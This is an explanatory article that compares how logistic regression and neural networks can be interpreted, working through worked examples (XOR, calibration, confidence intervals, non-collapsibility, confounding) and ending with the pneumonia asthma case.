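# Why neural networks are harder to explain than logistic regression, and what tools exist for examining them

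## What are logistic regression and neural networks, and what does explaining one mean?

Logistic regression is a statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient has an illness or a borrower will repay. Medical researchers and lenders have long used it, partly because people can understand the resulting model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO credit score, trains its credit models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason. A neural network can also estimate a probability from measurements, and it can do other jobs, such as writing a program or describing a photograph, for which hardly anyone would try logistic regression on the raw data. People generally find neural networks much harder to explain, though how much harder depends on what they want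 explained. The two kinds of model are also more closely related than their reputations suggest.

### Logistic regression

A logistic regression multiplies each input variable by a number, then adds the results and a constant. For example, an invented model of whether a patient has an illness uses two input variables, age in years and "smoker", which is 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else.

log-odds of illness = −4 + 0.05 × age + 0.7 × smoker

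The numbers 0.05 and 0.7 are the coefficients, and each is how much the log-odds change when its input variable goes up by one. The constant, −4, is the intercept.

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 0.8/0.2, or four to one. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The detour through logarithms has a practical purpose. A weighted sum can come out as any number at all, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. Log-odds run from minus infinity to plus infinity, which leaves room for any sum. Log-odds of zero correspond to a probability of one half, positive log-odds to "more likely than not". The sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve, converts them back:

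probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

For a 50-year-old non-smoker, the sum is −4 + 2.5 + 0 = −1.5, and the sigmoid turns that into a probability of 0.18. For a smoker of the same age, the sum is −4 + 2.5 + 0.7 = −0.8, which gives 0.31.

In real use, the three numbers would come from data. To produce a fitted model, a computer takes records of patients whose outcomes doctors already know and searches for the intercept and coefficients that make those outcomes most probable.

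### Neural networks

A neural network consists of many small units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Like a logistic regression, each neuron multiplies each value it receives by a number of its own, then adds up the results and a constant. It then puts the sum through a simple function and passes on the result. A common choice of function is ReLU (short for "rectified linear unit"), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so its graph is flat up to zero and then rises in a straight line. Teaching material from Stanford University lists ReLU, the sigmoid and tanh (an S-shaped curve similar to the sigmoid) as the popular options.

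The number that a neuron passes on is its activation. The activations of a whole layer, written in a row, form a vector, and that vector is what the next layer receives. Layers between the inputs and the output are hidden layers. The multipliers and constants are together the network's weights, although specialists often keep the separate name "bias" for the constants. With one hidden layer and a yes-or-no output, the whole calculation fits on two lines:

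hⱼ = ReLU(bⱼ + wⱼ₁x₁ + … + wⱼₙxₙ), for each hidden neuron j

log-odds = c + v₁h₁ + … + vₘhₘ

Here the x's are the input variables, the h's are the activations, and the remaining letters are weights. A sigmoid then converts the log-odds to a probability, as before.

If we delete the hidden layer, the second line takes the inputs directly and becomes log-odds = c + v₁x₁ + … + vₙxₙ, which is a logistic regression. The illness model is therefore a neural network with one neuron. An astronomy paper, *Photometric Completeness Modelled With Neural Networks* (2024), introduces neural networks this way and calls the single sigmoid neuron exactly equivalent to logistic regression.

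Deeper networks are also closely related to logistic regression. *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2018) describes a network classifier as a logistic regression performed on quantities that its hidden layers compute. Such a network is usually fitted using the same measure of error as logistic regression. The two differ in where the quantities in the final sum come from. A person chose age and smoking for the illness model, whereas a network's fitting procedure works out the hidden quantities and their final multipliers at the same time.

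A second example shows what the hidden layer buys. This network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either on (1) or off (0), and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

log-odds = −1 + 2h₁ − 4h₂

There are only four possible inputs, so a short table covers everything it can do.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | log-odds | probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 |
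| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 |

If we count any probability above one half as "yes", the output is "yes" when exactly one input is on. This rule, called "exclusive or" or XOR, is a standard classroom example. Lecture slides from Wellesley College use the same two hidden neurons with slightly different numbers in the last step.

No logistic regression on x₁ and x₂ can follow this rule. Suppose one did, with intercept a and coefficients b₁ and b₂. The two "yes" cases require a + b₁ and a + b₂ to be positive, so their total, 2a + b₁ + b₂, must be positive. But the two "no" cases require a and a + b₁ + b₂ to be negative, and these also add up to 2a + b₁ + b₂, which cannot be both positive and negative.

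The network avoids the contradiction because of the bend in each ReLU. Without the ReLUs, the three lines reduce to log-odds = 3 − 2x₁ − 2x₂, a logistic regression that wrongly gives a confident "yes" when both inputs are off. The same happens at any depth, because even a hundred layers of weighted sums without bends are equivalent to a single weighted sum.

Both hidden neurons in this example have an obvious meaning because a person chose the weights. The first counts how many inputs are on, and the second is active only when both are. The online AI textbook at artint.info gives a similar example in *Feedforward Neural Networks*, for the rule "x and y, or else z without x". One hidden neuron there stands for "x and y", the other for "z without x", and the output comes within about 0.7% of the right answer. Training a network on data doesn't guarantee neurons with such clear meanings. As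 Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

### The size of a current language model

The illness model has three adjustable numbers and the XOR network has nine. Kimi K3, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. According to Reuters' *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026), Moonshot called it the largest open-weight system in the world, meaning the largest whose weights anyone may download. In October the French company Mistral also released the weights of a model with 1 trillion adjustable numbers, as Stanciuc reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

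The inputs also differ. A language model receives text that software has split into word pieces, such as short words, fragments of longer ones and punctuation marks. According to its model card, *Kimi K3* has a vocabulary of about 160,000 pieces and accepts at most 1,048,576 pieces as input. The first input variable in the illness model is always age, whereas the seventeenth word piece in a language model's input may be "not" in one text and a comma in the next. The seventeenth position therefore has no fixed meaning that a person could attach a coefficient to.

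The model first replaces every word piece with a vector. The vectors then pass through 93 layers, which contain weighted sums, bends more elaborate than ReLU, and a mechanism called attention, which lets the calculation at one word piece draw on other pieces of the text. The model uses only some of its weights for each word piece, about 104 billion, because it selects 16 of 896 blocks of weights, known as experts. The last step is in effect a logistic regression with many possible answers, one for each word piece that could come next.

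### Three things people mean by explaining a model

Lipton argued that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas, and people who ask for an explanation also want different things. Some want to follow the calculation from input to output. Others, such as a patient or a rejected borrower, want to know why the model gave one particular answer. A scientist or a regulator may care less about any single case than about which patterns in the data the model has learned to rely on and how it will treat new cases.

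In the illness model, one line of arithmetic largely meets all these requests. The calculation for the 50-year-old smoker is −4 + 2.5 + 0.7. Its terms also give a first explanation of why the model produced that answer, and the formula with age and smoking left blank states everything the model has learned. This overlap is probably much of the reason logistic regression is considered self-explanatory.

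In the XOR network, the calculation is still easy to follow, but following it doesn't by itself explain the answer or reveal the general rule. With x₁ on and x₂ off, h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0, and the log-odds are −1 + 2 = 1, so the answer is "yes". "Because x₁ is on" is at best half an explanation, since if x₂ were on as well, x₁ being on would make the answer "no". Any account of what x₁ contributed therefore has to mention x₂. The general rule, "exactly one input is on", appears nowhere in the nine weights, so a reader has to work it out from the table of inputs and answers. This is quick with four rows, but a table for thirty such inputs would have more than a billion.

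Knowing the rule does not settle how the model calculates, either. Consider this formula:

log-odds = −1 + 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 4x₁x₂

The formula has no hidden neurons. It is a logistic regression with the product x₁x₂ added as a third input variable, and it matches the network on all four rows of the table. But when both inputs are one half, the network's log-odds are 1 and the formula's are 0. A tester who tried only zeros and ones would never find the difference. Barez and colleagues point out that two large models can likewise behave identically on a set of tests while one relies on robust patterns and the other on a brittle shortcut that fails only when conditions change.

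Their survey sorts research methods along roughly these lines. Behavioural evaluation examines what outputs a model produces, and input attribution identifies which inputs mattered. Mechanistic interpretability studies the parts inside the model, and the survey uses the term only for work that also intervenes on those parts to see what changes. This requires more than following the arithmetic. A full printout of the steps a computer performs when it runs Kimi K3 would be a correct record of how the model produced an answer, but hardly anybody would accept it as an explanation.

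Anyone with enough storage space can download Kimi K3, print every weight, and record every activation while it runs. Barez and colleagues contrast this with the brain, whose internal states are far harder to observe or alter. Reading all the weights at one per second would take almost 89,000 years, and reading just the 104 billion used for a single word piece would take about 3,300. Even a reader who finished would still not know what the numbers were about. The logistic regression coefficient 0.7 is labelled "smoker" because a person put that column in the data, but a weight between two neurons in the middle of a network has no label. What it does depends on what those neurons respond to, which somebody would have to find out first.

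Outsiders cannot get even the unlabelled weights of many of the strongest models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the top four models in one widely used ranking on 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four were open. Moonshot's own technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), put its model behind two closed ones, Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI. People outside the company can usually do little more with a closed model than send inputs and read outputs. Even when the weights can be downloaded, other information may be missing. None of the sixteen notable open releases Mozilla examined came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI asks for, which makes it harder to trace an answer back to the examples behind it. There are exceptions, such as Switzerland's national model, for which a public consortium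 has published the weights, data and training code.

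## What can be asked of a fitted logistic regression?

Suppose the illness model had been fitted to real patient records, so that −4, 0.05 and 0.7 were estimates. An analyst could then ask a standard set of questions about it. Statisticians have worked out a calculation to answer each one, and ordinary software does most of them in a fraction of a second.

### Direction and size

The coefficient for smoking is positive, so at any given age the model assigns smokers a higher probability of illness. Adding 0.7 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by exp(0.7), or about 2.0, so smoking doubles the odds. This multiplier, called the odds ratio, is the same at every age because age adds the same amount to the log-odds of smokers and non-smokers. Each extra year of age multiplies the odds by about 1.05, and 14 extra years have the same effect as smoking (0.7/0.05 = 14).

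The change in probability does depend on age:

| Age | Non-smoker | Smoker | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.6% | 14.2% | 6.6 points | 2.0 |
| 50 | 18.2% | 31.0% | 12.8 points | 2.0 |
| 70 | 37.8% | 55.0% | 17.2 points | 2.0 |

Smoking adds about 13 percentage points to the probability at age 50 and 17 at age 70. At still greater ages the gap narrows, since no probability can exceed 100%. Doubling the odds doesn't double the probability; at 70, a smoker's probability is only about 1.5 times a non-smoker's. According to the university lecture notes *Logistic Regression*, many people misread results because they treat "odds" and "probability" as interchangeable.

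Medical researchers accept odds ratios partly because of how they collect data. To study a rare disease, they often recruit a few hundred people who have it and a similar number who don't. They can't tell from such a sample how common the disease is, or how many times more likely smokers are than non-smokers to get it. But they can still estimate the odds ratio correctly, because choosing the numbers of ill and healthy people changes only the model's intercept.

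### Certainty

A different sample of patients would have produced a slightly different coefficient. The standard error estimates how much the coefficient would typically vary between samples, and it comes from the same calculation that fits the model.

To find the coefficients that make the recorded outcomes most probable, software maximises the log-likelihood. This is a sum with one term per record, log(p) for each person who fell ill and log(1 − p) for each person who did not, where p is the model's probability of illness. Consider a model with a single coefficient b, which multiplies a single input x. As b changes, the log-likelihood rises or falls at the rate

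slope = Σ x(y − p)

where y is 1 for ill people and 0 for the others, and Σ means "add up over all records". At the estimate, the top of the hill, the slope is zero. At the true value of b it usually isn't, because by chance slightly too many or too few people fell ill. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the slope at the true value has variance

I = Σ x²p(1 − p)

The same sum, I, is also the curvature of the hill, or how quickly the slope falls as b increases. The distance between the estimate and the truth is therefore roughly the slope at the true value divided by I. Since the slope has variance I, this distance has variance I/I², or 1/I, and the standard error is the square root of that. The more sharply the hill curves, the more precise the estimate.

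With several coefficients, I becomes a table of numbers called the Fisher information matrix. The entry for inputs j and k is Σ xⱼxₖp(1 − p), with the intercept treated as an input that always equals 1. The diagonal of the matrix's inverse contains the variances of the coefficients. Rodríguez's *Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* gives this inverse as (X′WX)⁻¹, where X holds the inputs and, for individual records, W holds the values of p(1 − p).

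For example, in a sample of 285 smokers and 285 non-smokers, all aged 50, age is the same for everyone, so its effect becomes part of the intercept. That leaves two numbers to estimate, the intercept and the smoking coefficient. Each non-smoker adds 0.182 × 0.818 = 0.149 to the intercept's entry in the matrix, and each smoker adds 0.310 × 0.690 = 0.214 to all four entries.

| | Intercept | Smoking |
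|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 103.5 | 61.0 |
| Smoking | 61.0 | 61.0 |

The bottom-right entry of the inverse is 103.5/(103.5 × 61.0 − 61.0 × 61.0), or about 0.04. The standard error of the smoking coefficient is the square root of that, 0.2, and it would be half as large with four times as many patients.

A coefficient estimate of 0.7 with a standard error of 0.2 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 ± 1.96 × 0.2, which runs from 0.308 to 1.092. Exponentiating both ends gives a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, from about 1.36 to 2.98. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals they built this way would contain the true value.

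The Wald test uses the same two numbers to check whether the true coefficient could be zero. It divides the estimate by its standard error, giving z = 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. If smoking made no difference, a value at least this far from zero would occur only about five times in 10,000.

The inverted matrix also gives the uncertainty of a prediction. *Logistic Regression* illustrates this with a diabetes model fitted to records of 200 women of the Pima, a Native American people. For women with a past pregnancy and a diastolic blood pressure of 80, the 95% interval for the probability of diabetes is 31% to 49%.

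### Whether the model needs a variable

Another way to test smoking's coefficient is to remove smoking from the model, refit it and see how much the log-likelihood drops. Twice the drop is the likelihood-ratio statistic. If the true coefficient is zero, then in large samples the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution and exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. The same method can test several variables at once, but the chi-squared distribution depends on how many coefficients are removed. When *Logistic Regression* adds age and blood glucose to the Pima model, the statistic is 52.03. If neither variable mattered, the chance of a value at least that large would be about five in a trillion.

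The Wald test takes less computation because it needs only one fit, and with plenty of data the two tests usually agree. They can disagree when an effect is very strong. Yee (2020), in *On the Hauck-Donner Effect in Wald Tests*, studied a flaw in which the Wald statistic begins to shrink as the estimate moves further from zero, so that stronger evidence looks weaker. Yee proved that in a table of two groups and two outcomes, this can happen only if the log of the odds ratio is at least 2 (an odds ratio above about 7). The smoking coefficient is well below 2.

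### Fit and calibration

A variable can pass both tests in a model that fits badly. The usual measure of overall fit is the deviance, which for individual yes-or-no records equals −2 times the log-likelihood. It would be zero for a model that predicted every outcome correctly with complete certainty. UCLA's tutorial *Logit Regression* uses invented data on 400 applicants to graduate school. The deviance falls from 499.98 with only an intercept to 458.52 when test scores, grades and college prestige are added. The difference of 41.46 is a likelihood-ratio statistic for the whole model and is far too large to be due to chance, yet it is only about 8% of the original deviance. There is no standard cut-off for a good deviance with individual records because, as Rodríguez explains, it doesn't follow a chi-squared distribution.

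Analysts find where a model goes wrong by looking at residuals, the differences between outcomes and predicted probabilities. For a 50-year-old smoker the residual can only be 0.69 (ill) or −0.31 (not ill), so a plot of raw residuals shows mostly stripes. Analysts can instead average the residuals of similar people or, as Dunn and Smyth proposed in 1996, replace each outcome with a random number. A 50-year-old smoker who stayed well gets a number between 0 and 0.69, and one who fell ill gets a number between 0.69 and 1. If the model is right, these numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every age, so a visible trend indicates a problem.

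Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the people with a predicted risk of 30% fall ill. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two British models of heart disease risk that ranked people almost equally well. With a treatment threshold of 20% risk, the well-calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men, while the other, which overestimated risk, would select 206.

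A basic check compares the average predicted risk with the actual rate. A stricter one fits a second logistic regression to new patients, with the first model's log-odds as its only input. The coefficient in this second model, the calibration slope, should be 1, and a lower value means the original predictions were too extreme. The calibration intercept, which analysts calculate with the slope held at 1, should be 0, and a negative value means the model overestimated risk. Van Calster and colleagues describe a logistic regression for coronary artery disease, developed on 5,677 patients in Europe and America, that had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 on patients in Innsbruck. Its predictions there were too high and too extreme until researchers re-estimated the coefficients.

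Even specialists can misread these numbers. *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques*, published in 2026, reports an intercept of −1.83 for a logistic regression and interprets it as underestimated risk. It almost certainly indicates overestimated risk. The paper also reports an average gap of 34 percentage points between predicted and observed rates, and the predictions could hardly have been 34 points too low when only 14.7% of the women had the condition.

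Good calibration isn't enough to make a model useful. If half of all patients are ill, a model that assigns everyone a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated on average but doesn't help a doctor tell which patients are ill.

### One person's score

An analyst can explain a single prediction using the terms of the sum, each of which is a coefficient times the person's value. For the 50-year-old smoker, age contributes 2.5 and smoking contributes 0.7. These and the intercept add up to exactly the predicted log-odds of −0.8.

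The contributions depend on a starting point. The 2.5 for age compares this patient with someone aged zero, which is rarely helpful. If the typical patient is 45, the analyst can measure age from 45 instead. Age then contributes 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, the intercept becomes −1.75, and the total is still −0.8. The difference between two people's scores is the same whatever the starting point. A 70-year-old non-smoker scores 0.3 higher than the 50-year-old smoker, 1.0 more for age and 0.7 less for smoking.

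The contributions add up exactly only in log-odds. On the probability scale, a feature's contribution depends on the order in which features are added. The intercept alone gives a probability of 1.8%. Adding smoking first raises it by about 2 percentage points, while adding smoking after age raises it by 13.

### The summary table

Statistical software prints many of these answers together. The example in statsmodels' *Discrete Choice Models Overview*, the guide to a Python package, uses a classic dataset on 32 economics students. The outcome is whether a student's grade improved, and the inputs are the student's grade average, the score on an economics test, and whether the student was taught by a new method. The printed columns appear here as rows:

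| Printed column | Grade average | Test score | New method | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 2.826 | 0.095 | 2.379 | Which direction, and how much? |
| Standard error | 1.263 | 0.142 | 1.065 | How precise is the estimate? |
| z | 2.238 | 0.672 | 2.234 | How many standard errors is it from zero? |
| p-value | 0.025 | 0.501 | 0.025 | How often would chance alone do this? |
| 95% interval | 0.351 to 5.301 | −0.182 to 0.373 | 0.292 to 4.465 | Which values fit the data? |

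The new method has an odds ratio of exp(2.379), or about 10.8, with a confidence interval from 1.3 to 87. The students' results therefore favour the new method but leave the size of its effect very uncertain. For the test score, the coefficient's confidence interval includes zero, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

Above the coefficients, statsmodels prints the log-likelihood with the inputs (−12.890) and without them (−20.592). Twice the difference, 15.4, is the likelihood-ratio statistic for all three inputs together, with a p-value of 0.0015. The "pseudo R-squared" of 0.374 is the proportion by which the inputs bring the log-likelihood closer to zero.

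R, another widely used statistics program, prints the same first four columns and puts the deviances underneath. A separate command calculates the intervals, by default from likelihood-ratio tests. *Logistic Regression* recommends these over Wald intervals because they remain accurate when the uncertainty is lopsided, as it may be in small samples. In UCLA's example with 400 applicants, the two kinds barely differ. Neither program's standard summary includes odds ratios, a calibration check or any one person's contributions, so the analyst must calculate those separately.

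### What the answers assume

These calculations can be done on any fitted model, including a bad one. The usual interpretation of the results is valid only if four conditions hold. Even then, a coefficient describes an association, which may not be causal.

The model has the correct form only if the log-odds are really a weighted sum of the inputs. In the illness model, this means that each year of age adds the same amount to the log-odds and that smoking adds 0.7 at every age. To check the effect of age, an analyst can sort patients into age groups, plot the log-odds of illness in each group against age, and see whether the points lie near a straight line. If they curve, adding the square of age as another input may correct the model, just as adding a product allowed a logistic regression to follow the XOR rule.

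The records should be independent, meaning that once the model has taken the inputs into account, one patient's outcome carries no information about another's. If a clerk enters every patient twice, the coefficients stay the same, but the Fisher information doubles and the standard error for smoking falls from 0.2 to 0.14, although nobody has learned anything new. Repeat visits by the same patient cause a milder version of this error.

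To judge whether a logistic regression has enough data, researchers often follow a rule of ten "events" per input, where events are records with the rarer outcome. Only 11 of the 32 economics students improved, which is fewer than four events per input. *Prehabilitative parenteral nutrition and surgery-related muscle loss*, a published 2026 study of 115 surgical patients, had only 18 events for six inputs, or three per input, so it presents its logistic regression as exploratory.

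The rule of ten events per input has weak support. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* (van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) simulated 465 scenarios with 10,000 datasets each and found that small samples exaggerate coefficients. The amount of exaggeration also depends on the total number of records and the strength of the effect. In one group of simulations with six to ten events per input, the average exaggeration was 8.4% and the worst was 31%. Firth's correction, which adds a penalty during fitting, reduced the average to 0.4%.

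Even with a large dataset, a logistic regression's coefficients and significance tests can be unreliable if the number of inputs is also large. *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Sur and Candès, 2018) reports a simulation with 4,000 records and 800 inputs. The software printed its usual table, but the coefficients were about 1.5 times their true values. The estimates for inputs with no real effect had a spread of 4.75, compared with the 2.66 predicted by the Fisher information, and a likelihood-ratio test gave false positives 10.8% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

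**No perfect separation.** Sometimes an input, or a combination of inputs, divides the "yes" records from the "no" records without exception. The log-likelihood then keeps rising as the coefficient grows, so there is no finite best value. This also happens when just one group has no variation in its outcomes. In an example from the online textbook chapter *Separation*, nobody without a certain risk factor had the condition, while about a third of people with the factor did. R stopped at a coefficient of 19.87 with a standard error of 1,773, which gives an odds ratio of 427 million and a Wald p-value of 0.99. A reader who looked only at the p-value would dismiss the risk factor as irrelevant. Firth's correction gives a finite estimate in such cases.

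### The full list of questions

People affected by a model, and people who audit it, often have two further questions. A rejected borrower may ask what would have to change to get a loan, and an auditor may ask which past records had the most influence on the coefficients. That makes seven:

1. In which direction does an input variable push the result, and how strongly?
2. How certain is that estimate?
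3. Does the model need the variable at all?
4. How well does the model fit, and do its probabilities match what happens?
5. What did each input variable contribute to one person's score?
6. What would have to change for the decision to be different?
7. Which records drove the fit?

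## When do a logistic regression's answers mislead, and can people follow them?

A logistic regression's coefficients can mislead readers even when the model has the right form, independent records, plenty of data and no separation. This happens mostly because readers treat a coefficient as a fact about one input variable, when its value also depends on which other variables are in the model. A more basic doubt is whether people can use the coefficients to work out what the model will do.

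### Overlapping inputs

The sample of 285 smokers and 285 non-smokers gave a smoking coefficient of 0.7 with a standard error of 0.2. Suppose the researchers also test everyone's blood for nicotine and put both variables in the model. If the test agrees with the patient's own answer about smoking for all but 15 people in each group, only those 30 people can show which variable matters, and that is a small sample.

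If the test adds no information of its own, the standard error of the smoking coefficient rises from 0.2 to about 0.44. An estimate of 0.7 then has a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 1.57. In about one sample in eighteen, smoking would get a negative coefficient, as if it protected people from the illness.

The sum of the two coefficients stays almost as precise as before, with a standard error of about 0.2. Since most patients have either both a "yes" and a positive test or neither, their predictions depend only on that sum, and the model predicts about as well as it did without the test. Checks of fit and calibration therefore won't reveal the problem. Both variables may be non-significant in separate Wald tests, even though removing both would make the model clearly worse. An analyst who checks the correlations between inputs before fitting will usually spot the overlap, and can drop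 one variable or combine the two.

More data would shrink these standard errors. It would not help with a different kind of sign change, which happens when someone adds or removes a variable related to the one of interest. Lipton gives the example of flu vaccination, which may go with higher or lower flu risk depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Some invented figures show how:

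| | Vaccinated who caught flu | Unvaccinated who caught flu |
|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Under 65 | 2 of 200 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| Everyone | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) | 56 of 1,000 (5.6%) |

A logistic regression that predicts flu from vaccination alone gives vaccination a coefficient of +0.41. Adding age group changes that to about −0.80. Both coefficients are correct. Vaccinated people in this population catch flu more often than unvaccinated people because most of them are old, but within each age group they catch it half as often. Someone who saw only the first model could easily conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

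### Odds ratios that change when an unrelated input is added

Age changed the vaccination coefficient because old people were more likely to be vaccinated. In ordinary linear regression, where the weighted sum directly predicts a quantity such as income, an added variable shifts the existing variables' coefficients only if it is related to those variables, apart from chance variation. In logistic regression, an added variable can shift the coefficients even when it is unrelated to the existing variables. Mood (2010), in a sociology article also called *Logistic Regression*, created artificial data in which IQ and sex both affect whether students go to university but are uncorrelated with each other. The odds ratio for IQ was 2.24 in a model without sex and 2.69 in a model with it.

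Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. Morris, Walker and colleagues (2021) show it in *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually-randomised trials* with an imaginary trial of 40 patients, small enough to check by hand. The patients come from two groups, one much sicker than the other, and half of each group gets a treatment that is harmful in this example.

| | Deaths without treatment | Deaths with treatment | Odds ratio | Increase in risk |
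|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 | 40 points |
| Group B | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 9 | 40 points |
| Both together | 6 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 5.4 | 40 points |

The odds ratio is 9 in each group but 5.4 overall. The treatment is split evenly within each group, so imbalance isn't the cause. The odds ratio changes because combining the groups averages their probabilities, and the log-odds of an average probability is not the average of the log-odds. The increase in risk, by contrast, is 40 percentage points in each group and overall.

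Morris and colleagues argue that this isn't bias, because the two odds ratios describe different comparisons. The odds ratio of 9 is for treated versus untreated patients in the same group, while 5.4 is for treated versus untreated patients across a population that is half A and half B. If the population had three times as many patients from group A as from group B, the overall odds ratio would be 6.

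Mood explains the effect with a hidden quantity. Imagine that everyone has a propensity to go to university, equal to the weighted sum of their inputs plus random noise, and that people go if it exceeds zero. Logistic regression is equivalent to this picture with the variance of the noise fixed at 3.29 (π²/3). If the analyst leaves out a variable that matters, its variation becomes part of the noise. The fitting procedure can't let the noise grow, so it shrinks all the coefficients instead, by a factor of roughly

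√(3.29 / (3.29 + b²v))

where b is the coefficient of the missing variable and v is its variance. With v = 1 and b = 2, the factor is 0.67. In Mood's simulations, a coefficient with a true value of 1 came out at 0.61 in that case, somewhat lower than the formula predicts. With b = 0.5 it came out at 0.95, which hardly matters.

*Rothman diagrams* (2023) explains that non-collapsibility moves an odds ratio towards 1 but never past it, and that the shift is large only if the effect is strong and the groups have very different risks. It therefore doesn't change the sign of a coefficient. Mood adds that it doesn't change the ranking of variables within one model either.

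Comparing odds ratios between models can mislead. If the odds ratio for smoking is 2.0 in one country and 2.5 in another, smoking may be more harmful in the second country, or other causes of illness may vary less there. The same problem arises when a researcher adds variables one at a time to see how much of an effect they "account for".

Mood's 2017 follow-up describes a widespread change in how researchers report such results since the earlier article, but evidently not everyone has changed. *On estimands in sequential target trial emulation* (2026) cites a review of 38 medical studies that analysed ordinary patient records as if they came from a randomised trial. Thirty of them reported odds ratios or hazard ratios, which have the same weakness.

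### Coefficients read as causes

The second table in a medical paper often lists the coefficient or odds ratio of every variable in a model. Westreich and Greenland argue in *The Table 2 Fallacy* (2013) that listing them together invites readers to treat them all as the same kind of effect.

One example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. Smoking and age may affect both, so the researchers include them in the model. If no other factor distorts the comparison, the coefficient for HIV describes its whole effect on the log-odds of stroke. Smoking may also make people more vulnerable to HIV, but the model compares smokers with non-smokers who have the same HIV status, so the coefficient for smoking leaves out any stroke risk that smoking adds by making HIV infection more likely.

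In a made-up example that ignores age, suppose non-smokers without HIV have a 1% risk of stroke, smoking doubles the risk, and HIV triples it. Suppose 10% of non-smokers and 30% of smokers contract HIV. The average risk is then 1.2% for non-smokers (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 3%) and 3.2% for smokers (0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 6%). Smoking therefore multiplies the odds of a stroke by about 2.7, but its odds ratio in the model is only about 2.

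The problem gets worse if an unmeasured cause, such as a stressful job, leads to both smoking and strokes. The HIV coefficient is still right, because stress is related to HIV only through smoking, which the model adjusts for. The smoking coefficient is now wrong even as a partial effect, since it includes some of the harm done by stress.

The age coefficient is also wrong. If age and stress both make people more likely to smoke, a young smoker is more likely to be stressed than an old one. Comparing old and young smokers therefore also compares calmer people with more stressed ones. The researchers can't fix this by dropping smoking from the model, because then the HIV coefficient would be wrong.

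Westreich and Greenland recommend fitting a separate model for each variable whose total effect matters. A guide for stroke researchers, *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, goes further and advises against reporting coefficients other than the main exposure's. That is reasonable for a study of one exposure, but a bank's credit model has no main exposure. Its developers chose the inputs to predict repayment, so Westreich and Greenland's warning applies to every coefficient.

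### The asthma rule

A well-known medical case shows how such a coefficient can be dangerous and why it helps to be able to read it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a network had an 86% chance of ranking a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, compared with 77% for logistic regression. On another dataset, the gap was only about two percentage points.

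The project also tried a less accurate system that produced if-then rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The researchers took this to the doctors at their next meeting, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS talk abstract. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they did so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have put asthmatics in danger.

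The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers the risk. Its coefficient for asthma was negative, and the researchers could correct it by setting it to zero or to a positive number. They assumed that the networks had learned the same thing. According to Caruana and colleagues, the researchers could also have repaired the networks, for instance by retraining them without asthma as an input, but they rejected them because nobody knew what else might need repair. For example, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive care, and a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers went ahead only with models they could read, such as logistic regression.

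Someone could have tested a network by entering the same patient with and without asthma and comparing the two predictions. The pneumonia dataset that Caruana and colleagues analyse has 46 inputs, so testing each one this way would not have taken long. But a network's response to one input can depend on all the others, so these tests could easily miss a dangerous pattern confined to, say, young pregnant women with normal blood pressure. In a logistic regression without product terms, asthma has one coefficient for all patients, and a doctor who reads the list of coefficients will see it without having suspected asthma beforehand.

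The doctor also has to find the coefficient odd, so a harmful pattern that looked medically plausible would probably have gone unnoticed. When Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model, which shows the effect of each input as a curve, asthma again appeared protective, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspected the same cause, earlier or more aggressive care, but said this needed investigation.

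Researchers who want to correct the asthma coefficient can't work out the right value from the records alone, because hardly any of the asthmatics in them went without intensive care. The doctors have to supply knowledge of how such patients would fare. If the researchers instead delete asthma and refit the model, related inputs such as wheezing may take over part of asthma's effect.

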